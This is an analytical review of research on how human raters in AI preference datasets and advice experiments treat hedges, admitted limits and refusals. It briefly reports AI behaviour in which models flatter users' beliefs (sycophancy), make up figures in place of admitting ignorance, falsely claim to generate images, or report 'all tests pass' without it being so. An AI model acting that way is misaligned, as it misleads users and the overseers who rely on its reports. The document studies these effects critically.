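Zhou and colleagues conclude that human annotators are biased against uncertainty. The preference data alone cannot establish this, because the hedge count does not control for the many other differences between the two responses in a pair. One may be correct and the other wrong, or one may answer the question while the other avoids it.

In their own exam results, answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, and answers with a hedge 32%. This difference in accuracy could lead raters to favor strengthened answers even if they had no opinion about hedges. Suppose such a rater picks the correct answer when they notice that only one of the two is correct, and otherwise guesses. If the answers were as accurate as those in the exam, a rater who always noticed would favor strengthened answers over hedged ones by 21 points. A rater who noticed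 about two times in five would favor them by 8 points, roughly the gap in the preference data.

This calculation shows only that accuracy could explain the gap. The exam questions were hard, different models wrote the preference data, and many prompts in that data, such as requests for summaries, have no single correct answer. Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss many errors, especially in assertive text, so accuracy is less likely to explain the whole gap. A mixture of accuracy and rater bias against hedging seems most plausible, but we can't tell from the count how much each contributes.

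The pairwise results also suggest that content affects the choices. Plain text beat strengthened text by 9 points, and strengthened text beat hedged text by 8. If wording alone decided the choices, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that plain text beats hedged text by about 17 points, but the reported figure is 9. The simplest explanation is that each comparison uses different prompts, and perhaps different datasets, where the responses also differ in quality.

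Even if raters really do dislike hedges, this does harm mainly when the confident answer is wrong. To measure how often raters choose confident wrong answers, researchers would have to know which answers in the preference data were correct.

This uncertainty affects what developers should do about the penalty. Zhou and colleagues suggest training annotators to recognize a bias against hedges and adding more hedged text to the data. They also mention swapping the labels on some pairs, so that the hedged response becomes the chosen one, but warn that this could introduce new biases. If many hedged responses lost because they were wrong or unhelpful, swapping their labels would also teach the model to give worse answers.

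## Chatbot Arena voters mark down models that admit their limits

Zhou and colleagues could not tell from their hedge counts whether raters disliked hedges or worse answers. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such influences statistically, using votes from Chatbot Arena. They conclude that people clearly dislike models admitting their limits. However, their measure of these admissions also counts refusals, so part of the penalty may be for declining to help.

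On Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the user votes for one or declares a tie. Unlike paid annotators, these voters wrote the question themselves, so they know what they wanted. They also aren't told what to reward or asked to check facts, and many presumably asked because they didn't know the answer.

Li and colleagues used votes from 2023 and dropped ties and conversations with more than one turn. They set aside 400 pairs with unsafe user requests and sorted the rest into ten scenarios, such as code, advice and creative writing. They took 820 pairs from each of the two largest scenarios and 400 from each of the other eight, so that the most common kinds of question wouldn't dominate, for a total sample of about 5,200 pairs.

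### Turning votes into weights

The analysis had three steps:

1. GPT-4-Turbo rated most of 29 properties of each response from 0 to 3, including how friendly, clear, authoritative or well formatted it was. It also listed factual and other errors and graded them as minor, moderate or severe. The researchers measured length by counting words.
2. For each property, the pair got +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did, and 0 if they were about equal.
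3. A Bayesian logistic regression estimated how much each property contributed to the votes.

The regression has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a weighted sum of properties in place of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

Here φ is the +1, 0 or −1 for a property, and α is its weight. If two responses differ in only one property, the sum reduces to that property's weight, so sigmoid(α) is the chance that the response with more of it wins. A chance of 50% means voters are indifferent to the property. For example, if admitting limits had a weight of −0.4, a response that differed from its rival only by admitting a limit would win 40% of the time. If avoiding severe errors had a weight of 0.5, and the response also avoided severe errors that its rival made, it would win about 52% of the time.

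Li and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each kind of question. The regressions fitted to human votes predicted about 78% of them correctly. Each regression initially assumes that all the weights are close to zero and shifts them only as far as the votes support. This protects against chance patterns but shrinks the estimates for rare properties. Admitting limits is rare, with an average rating of 0.17 out of 3, so its true penalty may be larger than the estimate.

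Four of the authors checked the ratings for 100 responses and agreed with 95 of the ratings for admitting limits. High agreement is easier to reach because most responses admit no limits, so a rating of zero is usually right.

### What voters liked least

Admitting limits is among the three least preferred properties in all nine groups in the paper's main table, and last in five.

| Kind of question | Voters' three least preferred properties, lowest last |
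|---|---|
| Advice | harmless, admits limits, no minor errors |
| Communication (small talk and value judgments) | polite, corrects mistakes, admits limits |
| Creative writing | harmless, interactive, admits limits |
| Daily tasks | harmless, admits limits, no minor errors |
| Knowledge questions | interactive, admits limits, harmless |
| Unsafe requests | polite, harmless, admits limits |
| Unclear intent | no moderate errors, polite, admits limits |
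| User states an opinion | harmless, no minor errors, admits limits |
| User's question contains a mistake or bias | no moderate errors, admits limits, harmless |

The appendix covers seven more groups. Admitting limits is among the three least preferred properties in five of them, including code. The exceptions are exam questions and functional writing, such as emails and job applications. In both, an authoritative tone is among the three most preferred properties, so voters may still have rewarded confidence. Five of the 16 groups, such as questions with unclear intent, reuse pairs from the others, so the 16 results are not all independent.

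A low rank also does not necessarily mean a strong dislike. Avoiding minor errors is in the bottom three for advice and daily tasks, yet voters were close to indifferent to it on average. Li and colleagues show the values for admitting limits only as bars on charts, so the axes give just a rough idea of the range. The lowest value marked on the axis is 48% for advice and 30% for unsafe requests, so the penalty was probably slight for advice but could have been much larger for unsafe requests. They report the clearest dislike for unsafe requests and communication.

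They also collected the preferences of 32 language models on the same pairs. The table below gives the average chance across scenarios that a response beats its rival when the only difference is that it has fewer errors of a given severity.

| Fewer errors of this kind | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 62.86% | 76.19% | 65.27% |
| Moderate | 52.45% | 58.00% | 55.67% |
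| Minor | 49.01% | 50.11% | 50.54% |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that humans are less sensitive to errors than advanced models. Some of the gap may come from the method, because GPT-4-Turbo both marked the errors and judged the responses, so its votes should match its error labels better than anyone else's would. The checkers agreed with only 85% of the errors it listed, and mistaken labels make voters look more indifferent to errors than they are. Results for the other 31 models support this explanation, since even the highest figure among them was close to the human figure for severe errors. Still, voters probably did miss some errors, as Hosking and colleagues' raters did.

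Admitting limits is among GPT-4-Turbo's three least preferred properties for creative writing and for requests with unclear intent, but not in the other seven main groups. For unsafe requests, three other properties ranked lowest.

### Telling models to show the least popular properties

Li and colleagues next tested whether the weights could predict how people would judge new answers. They took 80 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo. In one condition, a system message told the model to show the three properties that voters liked most for that kind of question, and in another, the three they liked least. Two of the authors were the human judges.

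| Model | Win rate, no instruction | Three most preferred | Three least preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 23.75% | 25.00% | 3.75% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.00% | 50.00% | 35.00% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 28.75% | 28.75% | 23.75% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 35.00% | 38.75% | 32.50% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 19 wins to 3, a drop far too large to put down to chance. Llama 2 won only two fewer times, which could easily be chance. Asking the models for the popular properties hardly helped any of them, perhaps because they already wrote that way.

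The test cannot show how much admitting limits lowered the scores, because each instruction combined three properties. For advice, the model had to be harmless, admit its limits and avoid minor errors. Being harmless and accurate should not make an answer worse, so the admission is a plausible cause of the lower scores. But a model told to admit its limits may do so instead of answering, and judges would be right to mark that down. The two judges also knew the hypothesis, which could have influenced their choices.

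### "I cannot" may mean inability or refusal

GPT-4-Turbo's instructions for rating "admit limits" covered both limits on what the model can do and mistakes it has made. One example was "I cannot do something". GPT-4-Turbo rated this property without seeing the question, so "I cannot help with that" looked the same whether the user had asked for a live share price or for instructions to make a bomb. Admitted mistakes probably played little part, since a model rarely has an error to apologize for in its first reply.

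For unsafe requests, the three least preferred properties were being polite, being harmless and admitting limits. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" has all three. Voters probably disliked being refused, and the regression spread that penalty across the three properties.

The regression is supposed to hold other qualities constant, but none of the 29 properties directly records whether the response did what the user asked. Relevance comes close, but the researchers counted two responses as different in relevance only when one was entirely off topic. A response that gives no answer also makes few factual errors, so it tends to get credit for avoiding severe ones. The estimated effect of "admit limits" then includes some of the penalty for not answering. This happens both when a response says it can't answer and when it refuses to.

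Some refusals give no reason, so even a careful reader of the response has to look at the question to classify them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted models' refusals by the reason they gave. Ethics accounted for 70%, company policy for 6% and lack of ability for 1%, while 23% gave no reason. GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals.

### Win rates for refusals and admitted inability

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) separated the two kinds of response in 49,938 single-turn Arena pairs. Pasch labeled 3,500 responses by hand to train a classifier, which took the response and the start of the question as input. It assigned 88% of the responses held out from training to the correct one of five categories.

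Pasch's "ethical refusals" are refusals in the sense used here, and the "technical refusals" are admitted inability. Technical refusals also include responses that ask for missing information or context instead of answering. Pasch uses "disclaimer" for a response that mentions a limit or concern but still attempts the task. In one example of a technical disclaimer, the model says it cannot predict a football lineup for sure but suggests a likely one, which is close to a hedge.

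| Kind of response | Share of responses | Win | Loss | Tie | Win rate against normal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Admitted inability (technical refusal) | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Refusal (ethical refusal) | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

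These win rates count ties as non-wins, so an ordinary answer typically wins 36% of the time. Excluding ties, answers that admit inability win about 26% of votes and refusals win about 14%. Voters therefore penalize both, but refusals more heavily.

Pasch also ran regressions that control for which models were competing, the opponent's type of response, and the length of both responses and their similarity to the question. Admitted inability lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and refusal by 37. The refusal effect is larger than the raw gap of 28 points between refusals and normal answers, possibly because refusals often faced other refusals, which narrowed the raw gap. Another possible reason is that better models refused more. *User preferences for large language model refusals*, which also analyzes Arena votes, found that proprietary models gave higher-quality answers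 than open-source models but refused more often.

Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than admissions of technical limits because they sound moralizing, while people accept technical limits as a fact about the system. Differences between the prompts may also explain part of the gap. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags unsafe content, did not flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. These included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, which another model could easily answer. When a model admits that it lacks live data, the other model may well lack it too, so that model's answer is less likely to be much better. Voters were only slightly more forgiving of refusals when the prompt was flagged. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones.

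Longer refusals did better, but extra length did not significantly help admissions of inability. Both did slightly better when they stayed close to the user's question. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how chatbots decline requests, users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. Pasch's follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), found that automated judges rated ethical refusals more favorably than users did, but not technical ones.

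### How much of the penalty is left for admitted inability

About 70% of the refusals and disclaimers that Pasch's classifier found were technical. Although the two samples differ, this suggests that refusals on ethical grounds are unlikely to explain the whole penalty that Li and colleagues measured for admitting limits. Ethical refusals could still explain part of it outside the unsafe group, because a moderation tool would not have flagged most of the refused prompts.

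Later Arena data is consistent with this pattern but inconclusive. Findeis and colleagues found that refusing and acknowledging limits or uncertainty had equally weak negative associations with votes (both −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that users tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content.

The technical disclaimers are the best evidence in Pasch on how voters treat expressed doubt, because these responses still attempt an answer. They won about 43% of votes, excluding ties, and their estimated penalty in the regression was 10 points. The penalty for giving no answer was larger, which suggests that much of the dislike of admitted inability comes from the missing answer. The 10-point penalty could reflect dislike of the disclaimer itself, but it could also reflect weaker answers, since models may add disclaimers when their answers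 are weak and Pasch did not control for accuracy or completeness.

Whether the penalty on admitted inability is a bias depends on whether the other response was correct. One of Pasch's examples is a question about the current price of gold. A model without live data can admit that it doesn't know or make up a figure, and a voter who prefers the made-up figure rewards the worse response. The 13% win rate against normal answers combines such votes with votes for correct answers, because the classifier did not check accuracy. Li and colleagues had error labels, but they excluded samples that GPT-4-Turbo could not reliably check, such as those that required a web search. A model often has good reason to admit a limit on such questions.

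## Seven preference datasets compared

Li and colleagues, like Pasch, chose their categories in advance and studied only votes from Arena. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, published in October 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026, Rajiv Movva, Smitha Milli and colleagues instead used an algorithm to find how paired responses differ, and applied it to seven datasets. Raters generally favored direct, on-topic answers. How they treated expressions of doubt depended on the dataset and on whether the response also answered the question.

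### From paired responses to named features

The method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives a record of how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns 32 features for each dataset and reconstructs each difference from about four of them. A feature's value is positive if response A shows more of it and negative if response B does.
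3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". GPT-5-mini then applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its values.
4. A logistic regression estimates how the feature relates to raters' choices, with length held constant.

The regression for a single feature is

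P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, β and γ are their weights, and α allows for a general tendency to pick A. To turn β into a change in win rate, Movva and colleagues compare the predicted result when A has more of the feature with the predicted result when B does.

They also shuffled which response counted as A, so a change of −14 points means that the response with the feature wins roughly 43% of comparisons and loses 57%. The nine-point gap that Zhou and colleagues found between hedged and plain text is probably on the same scale.

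Written explanations from some raters in one dataset suggest that the features capture real reasons for their choices. The algorithm did not use these explanations, but about 60% of them matched at least one of the four most active features for the pair of responses, compared with 33% for four features picked at random from the inactive ones.

### Effects in each dataset

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and LMArena is another name for Arena. In PRISM, people around the world discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion with 21 models and ranked the responses. Participants in Community Alignment received the same instructions as those in PRISM, but a single model wrote all the responses. The Reddit data uses upvotes on comments written by people. PKU-SafeRLHF deals mainly with safety. A language model supplied most of the labels in Tulu 3, so it is weak evidence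 about human raters.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
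| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Claims it can generate images instead of saying it can't | −3 | 9% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits critique | +12 | 10% |
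| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative instead of assertive language | +3 | 12% |

Some of these effects could be due to chance. After correction for the number of tests, only 7 of LMArena's 22 features significantly predicted votes. Claiming to generate images is almost certainly not among those 7, because 11 other features have larger effects. In Community Alignment, 29 of 31 features were significant. Making the answer depend on circumstances has the second-smallest effect there, so it is probably one of the two that were not significant.

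In PKU-SafeRLHF, 7 of the 16 features were significant. Tentative language is very unlikely to be one of them, because ten features have larger effects. The 9-point effect for definitive answers is borderline. The effects listed for HH-RLHF, PRISM and Reddit are probably all significant, because they are among the larger ones in their datasets and the features occur often enough.

### Doubt, or a missing answer?

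The 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF, which looks like the clearest support for a general bias against uncertainty, is probably in part a penalty for not answering the question. The feature combines doubt with deflection. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, GPT-5 described a similar feature as deflecting the question "by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge".

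It may not explain the whole penalty, though. Another HH-RLHF feature, which covers apologies, refusals and pleasantries in place of substance, has a penalty of only 3 points. The harmful requests in the dataset complicate this comparison. Raters marked down responses that went along with violent or illegal requests by 14 points, so a refusal often helped a response win, which would offset the penalty for refusals elsewhere.

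A simple dislike of doubt does not easily explain the PRISM results. Raters penalized responses that declined to take any position, but they also penalized definitive opinions, and they favored neutral discussions of religion by 9 points. On contentious questions, they apparently wanted the model to engage with the topic and present more than one view. This does not show that they would welcome hedges on factual questions, since a balanced account of abortion is different from an uncertain answer about a date.

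The two PKU-SafeRLHF features suggest that raters penalize a missing answer more than tentative wording. A definitive answer gains 9 points when the alternative is "hedging or refusing", but tentative language on its own has no clear penalty. None of the other human-rated datasets comes as close to separating hedges from non-answers. The result may not apply to ordinary questions, because gentle wording can help in conversations about dangerous or upsetting subjects.

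LMArena also provides a rare comparison between admitted inability and a claim of ability. Voters were almost evenly split between responses that claimed to generate images and responses that said they couldn't. If the claims were false, neither response gave the user an image, so the admission wasn't competing with an actual answer, as it usually is. Unbiased voters should then have clearly preferred the admission because it was true. However, the classification doesn't record whether each claim was false, and some models may have offered a link or a drawing made of text characters.

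Two other features give stronger evidence that raters dislike caution. LMArena voters marked down cautious, noncommittal framing by 21 points. This category includes disclaimers and hypotheticals in responses that may still answer the question. Findeis and colleagues similarly found that Arena voters disfavored an avoidant tone (−0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1), slightly more than they disfavored acknowledging limits. But many Arena users ask for fiction or role play, where a disclaimer spoils the result. On Reddit, definitive answers gained 8 points, perhaps because voters like confidence, or because commenters who know the answer tend to give it without qualification.

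The 12-point preference for optimism in Community Alignment has little to do with whether the model doubts its own answer, because the feature concerns social and systemic criticism, such as objections to inequality. Reddit users instead favored responses that took a critical stance.

### Why the datasets disagree

Raters can penalize hedges only if one response in a pair hedges more than the other. Movva and colleagues call the differences that a dataset contains its measurable preferences, and these depend heavily on how developers produced the responses. Community Alignment's developers asked one model for several answers with "diverse values". The answers differ in content, such as luxury or budget travel, but have a fairly consistent style. Movva and colleagues found no feature for factual uncertainty in that dataset. PRISM's 21 models differed much more in tone and in whether they answered.

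The way pairs were chosen also affects the size of the gaps. PRISM participants ranked four responses, and the researchers compared only the best with the worst, which probably produces larger gaps than comparing two responses picked at random. For Reddit, they kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Differences of a few points between datasets therefore mean little.

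Instructions to raters are another likely cause. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that many annotation protocols leave the criteria vague and rely on the reward model to infer them from the raters' choices. Even expert raters then fall back on rules of thumb. The study's raters differed in their preferences about length and content from those in another collection of scientific answers, which the study attributes to differences in the raters, the procedure and the responses they were shown.

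Movva and colleagues compared five datasets directly by having GPT-5-mini label 10,000 pairs from each on the same twelve features. Some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, and LMArena voters liked the informal tone that PRISM raters disliked most. One feature was expressing "uncertainty or lack of knowledge instead of providing specific information". This definition combines doubt with a missing answer, so the results cannot show how raters in each dataset would treat a hedged answer that is otherwise complete.

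Developers often train on a mix of datasets. Standard reward models can't represent disagreement between groups of raters, so conflicting preferences may cancel out or combine unpredictably. A model trained mostly on HH-RLHF could learn to avoid expressing doubt in general, while more PRISM data might teach it to avoid strong opinions.

### Truthfulness and authority in Anthropic's data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) measured assertiveness more directly in an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF. The researchers took 15,000 pairs from the part of the dataset in which raters judged helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features chosen in advance, including which was more truthful and which was more "authoritative and assertive". The researchers then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to all the features at once,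 the same kind of model that Li and colleagues later used for Arena votes.

The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. If this means a rise from 50% to 56%, the other response wins 44% of the time, a gap of 12 points. That is close to the 14 points for uncertainty or deflection, even though the regression takes many more differences into account.

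When other features were equal, raters were more likely to prefer truthful responses and responses that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of their choices. Sharma and colleagues checked the ranking of features by leaving out a sixth of the data at a time, and by removing one feature at a time from the model. In some of these runs, an authoritative tone predicted choices better than agreement with the user did. Both accuracy and an authoritative tone therefore seem to have mattered to Anthropic's raters.

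However, GPT-4 judged truthfulness without looking anything up, and tone may have swayed it as it did Hosking and colleagues' raters. The definition of "authoritative" also covered responses that fail to express nuance, which is different from confident wording. None of the 23 features measured hedges or admitted inability. A response can sound less authoritative because it is chatty or brief, without expressing any doubt, so the regression is more direct evidence of a preference for assertiveness than of a penalty on hedges.

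### What the correlations leave open

Neither analysis can establish why raters chose as they did. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes, but a preference for names early in the alphabet would explain the choice just as well, and a standard preference model treats both explanations as equally plausible. Movva and colleagues controlled for only one other difference between responses, which was length.

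Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people the preferences that a model had inferred from each choice they made and let them correct the list. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people in each, these corrections improved predictions of the same people's other choices. Researchers could use the same method to ask raters whether a hedge had put them off, although people often misjudge their own reasons.

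Community Alignment contains a misleading correlation. Responses that emphasized environmental sustainability lost 34 points, even though 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. The examples suggest that raters objected to the sustainability advice because it was irrelevant. When one user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand to help the environment. Raters may also have rejected some expressions of doubt because they were irrelevant to the question.

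A reward model trained on this data might give low scores even to sustainability advice that a user has asked for. Movva and colleagues warn of a similar risk for HH-RLHF. Its raters may have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, but a model trained on their choices could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

The short descriptions can mislead. Two PRISM features are described as a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions, yet one gains 5 points and the other loses 8. Either the wording misses something that mattered to raters or one of the effects is noise. The features also explain HH-RLHF worst of the five main datasets. On average, they achieve 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, but they achieve 93% for LMArena and only 30% for HH-RLHF. The analysis that found the uncertainty penalty therefore misses much of what decided raters' choices in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's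 dataset.

The researchers filtered out requests with objectively correct answers, including mathematics and coding questions. They expected correctness to dominate raters' choices on such requests, and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. The results are therefore a poor guide to how raters judge an AI agent's reports on its work. A rater can often check an agent's claim to have fixed a bug by running the tests, but most of the remaining conversations concern advice, opinions and creative writing, where there is usually nothing comparable to check.

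The penalty on task reports could be smaller than the one in the table if raters check the work, or larger if they don't and take an admission as a sign of worse work. Restoring the coding questions would not settle this, because the method cannot distinguish an honest report of success from a false one. The sentence "all tests pass" has the same embedding whether or not the tests pass.

### Swapping the labels

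Movva and colleagues tried a label swap on refusals in LMArena, similar to the one Zhou and colleagues had suggested for hedges. They found the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and made the refusal the chosen response in up to 1,000 of them. They then trained reward models on the original and altered data, starting from Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model.

On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so training on the original votes had made the model favor unsafe responses. Scores on other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. The same swap also altered the Arena ranking. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

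The repair worked partly because the researchers knew what they were correcting. They had inspected the pairs with the largest values and found refusals of toxic requests, often alongside a response that complied. They did not test the method on hedges, where the right label is harder to determine. In HH-RLHF, the most evasive responses may well have the largest values of the uncertainty feature, in which case swapping those labels would reward evasion. Developers would have to check the answers to find the pairs in which the doubt was justified before they could safely repair the penalty on hedges.

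## Whether people dislike uncertainty itself: experiments on advice

Hedged answers are often vague, and hedging can make a speaker seem incompetent, so preference data rarely shows whether raters dislike uncertainty itself. Raters who dislike vagueness and incompetence might still welcome a clear, useful statement of uncertainty. Psychologists have tested this with human advisers, because they can change an adviser's wording while keeping the substance of the advice the same.

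### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Confidence is often good evidence of accuracy. If one doctor is 90% sure of a diagnosis and another is only 60% sure, and both judge their own accuracy well, a patient who knows nothing else should trust the surer one. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that confidence often correlated with accuracy in earlier studies, where advisers expressed whatever confidence they felt. People who followed the confident adviser may therefore have been rational. The same could be true of chatbot users, since the models Zhou and colleagues tested were right more often when they sounded certain.

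Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, use the term "confidence heuristic" for the shortcut of assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. They tested it in three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who estimated the chance that each of a series of stocks would rise. Both advisers called the same number of stocks correctly, but one was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. For example, if both were right about 65% of the time, the calibrated adviser would typically claim to be 65% sure and the overconfident one might claim 90%. An investor who believed the 90% figure would take too much risk.

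Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early announcement of the results, reports that two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser. Students also thought this adviser knew more. In the third experiment, they credited the overconfident adviser with more correct predictions, so confidence had distorted their impression of the advisers' records.

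These students may still have wanted informative advice. Sah and colleagues mention an argument that extreme estimates appeal to people because they distinguish more clearly between the options. An adviser who gives one stock a 90% chance and another 10% seems to tell an investor more than one who says 60% and 40%. If that is why the students favored the overconfident adviser, their mistake was to treat extreme numbers as better information.

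### When people learn who was right

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, studied how people judge a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong. In one of their two experiments, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and the other with doubt. Participants found the confident witness more credible at first, but found the unsure witness more credible after learning that both had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day.

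In later experiments with witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match. This could explain why confidence helped advisers in the stock experiments but hurt the witness in this one, because the mistake was easy to see here, while comparing two advisers over a long list of stocks takes effort.

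Sah and colleagues tested that explanation by varying how easily people could learn whether an adviser was right. In their second study, 377 participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from five photographs with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% sure, and was either always right or always wrong.

Participants who got no feedback could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. They rated confident advisers 3.54 out of 5 for credibility and unsure advisers 3.20. They also moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's, but 60% of the way towards an unsure adviser's.

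With free feedback, accuracy mattered far more. Advisers who were always wrong scored lower if they had been confident (2.39) than if they had been unsure (2.98). Accurate advisers scored about the same whether they were confident (4.41) or unsure (4.27).

In another version of the task, participants could buy feedback on each photograph with a lottery ticket. They bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was unsure, but 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. Confidence therefore discouraged participants from checking whether the adviser was right.

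Raters usually work without feedback, or have to spend time to get it. If they also check confident answers less, that would help explain why Hosking and colleagues' raters missed more errors in assertive text. The effect may be weaker with real chatbots, which are rarely wrong five times in a row and don't usually state a confidence of 95% or 30%.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

In the stock experiments, a single number showed both how likely a stock was to rise and how confident the adviser was. But an adviser can be confident about uncertain advice, for example when they are quite sure that a baseball team has a 57% chance of winning.

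Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, varied the two separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. They received advice from a different person for each game. The advice was always good, because the researchers took it from betting markets.

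Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but" and others gave only the prediction. The prediction was either certain, such as "The Chicago Cubs will win this game," or uncertain. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. The table combines Gaertig and Simmons's results from several of these studies.

| Wording | Compared with | Effect on ratings |
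|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but…" | The same advice without these words | Lower |
| "I am very confident that…" | The same advice without these words | Higher |
| A range, such as 197 to 217 points | A single figure | Not lower |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | "The Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance…" | "The Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that…" | A certain prediction | About the same |
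| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | "The Cubs will win" | Not lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | "The Cubs will win" | Lower |

Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice when they made their own predictions. In a laboratory study, they liked uncertain advice more when it gave a higher probability, which makes sense because a 90% chance is a better guide to a bet than a 55% chance.

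In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers. When the first adviser stated predictions as certain and the second gave approximate percentages, 82.4% chose the second. When the advisers swapped styles, only 16.2% did. Either way, about 83% chose the adviser who gave percentages.

This is strong evidence against a general dislike of uncertainty, but sport is a favorable setting for uncertain advice. People know that the better team sometimes loses, so an adviser who says the Cubs "will win" is plainly claiming too much. Someone who asks for the date of a treaty, however, expects a definite answer.

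The percentages also added information. A listener who hears "57%" learns that the adviser expects a close game, while "The Cubs will win" could mean a close game or an easy victory. "I am not sure, but" doesn't indicate how much doubt the adviser has. Participants may have disliked unsure advisers because they seemed incompetent, or because the phrase gave no useful information.

Neither explanation easily accounts for "probably," which lowered ratings when "more likely" did not. The two mean nearly the same thing, and neither gives a number. Perhaps "probably" sounds more casual. Whatever the reason, raters could penalize some everyday hedges even when the speaker doesn't admit to being unsure.

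A later paper, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), reports 12 studies of how people use uncertain advice. Most of the 17,615 participants predicted sports scores. Participants made their own forecast and then saw a best guess, usually from a statistical model. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In most of the studies, participants then chose which forecast to submit for a bonus.

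In all but one study, people were more likely to choose the advice when it came with a range, although the difference was not always significant. This held for good and poor advice, and for wide and narrow ranges. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that a range helps people judge their own guess. Someone who had predicted 70 points can see from the range that 70 is probably too high, which they could not tell from a best guess of 45 alone.

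Expressing doubt can even make an adviser seem more expert. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025), people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard seemed to lean more towards the overconfident adviser, so it is unclear which listeners favour moderately confident advisers.

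The 2025 research, which covered financial advice, product performance and sport, also found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert when their confidence varied, even if this lowered their average confidence. A rater who compares two answers to one question doesn't see this variation, so a model that hedges only when it should might impress a regular user and still lose each comparison in which it hedges.

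### Hedges from an AI system

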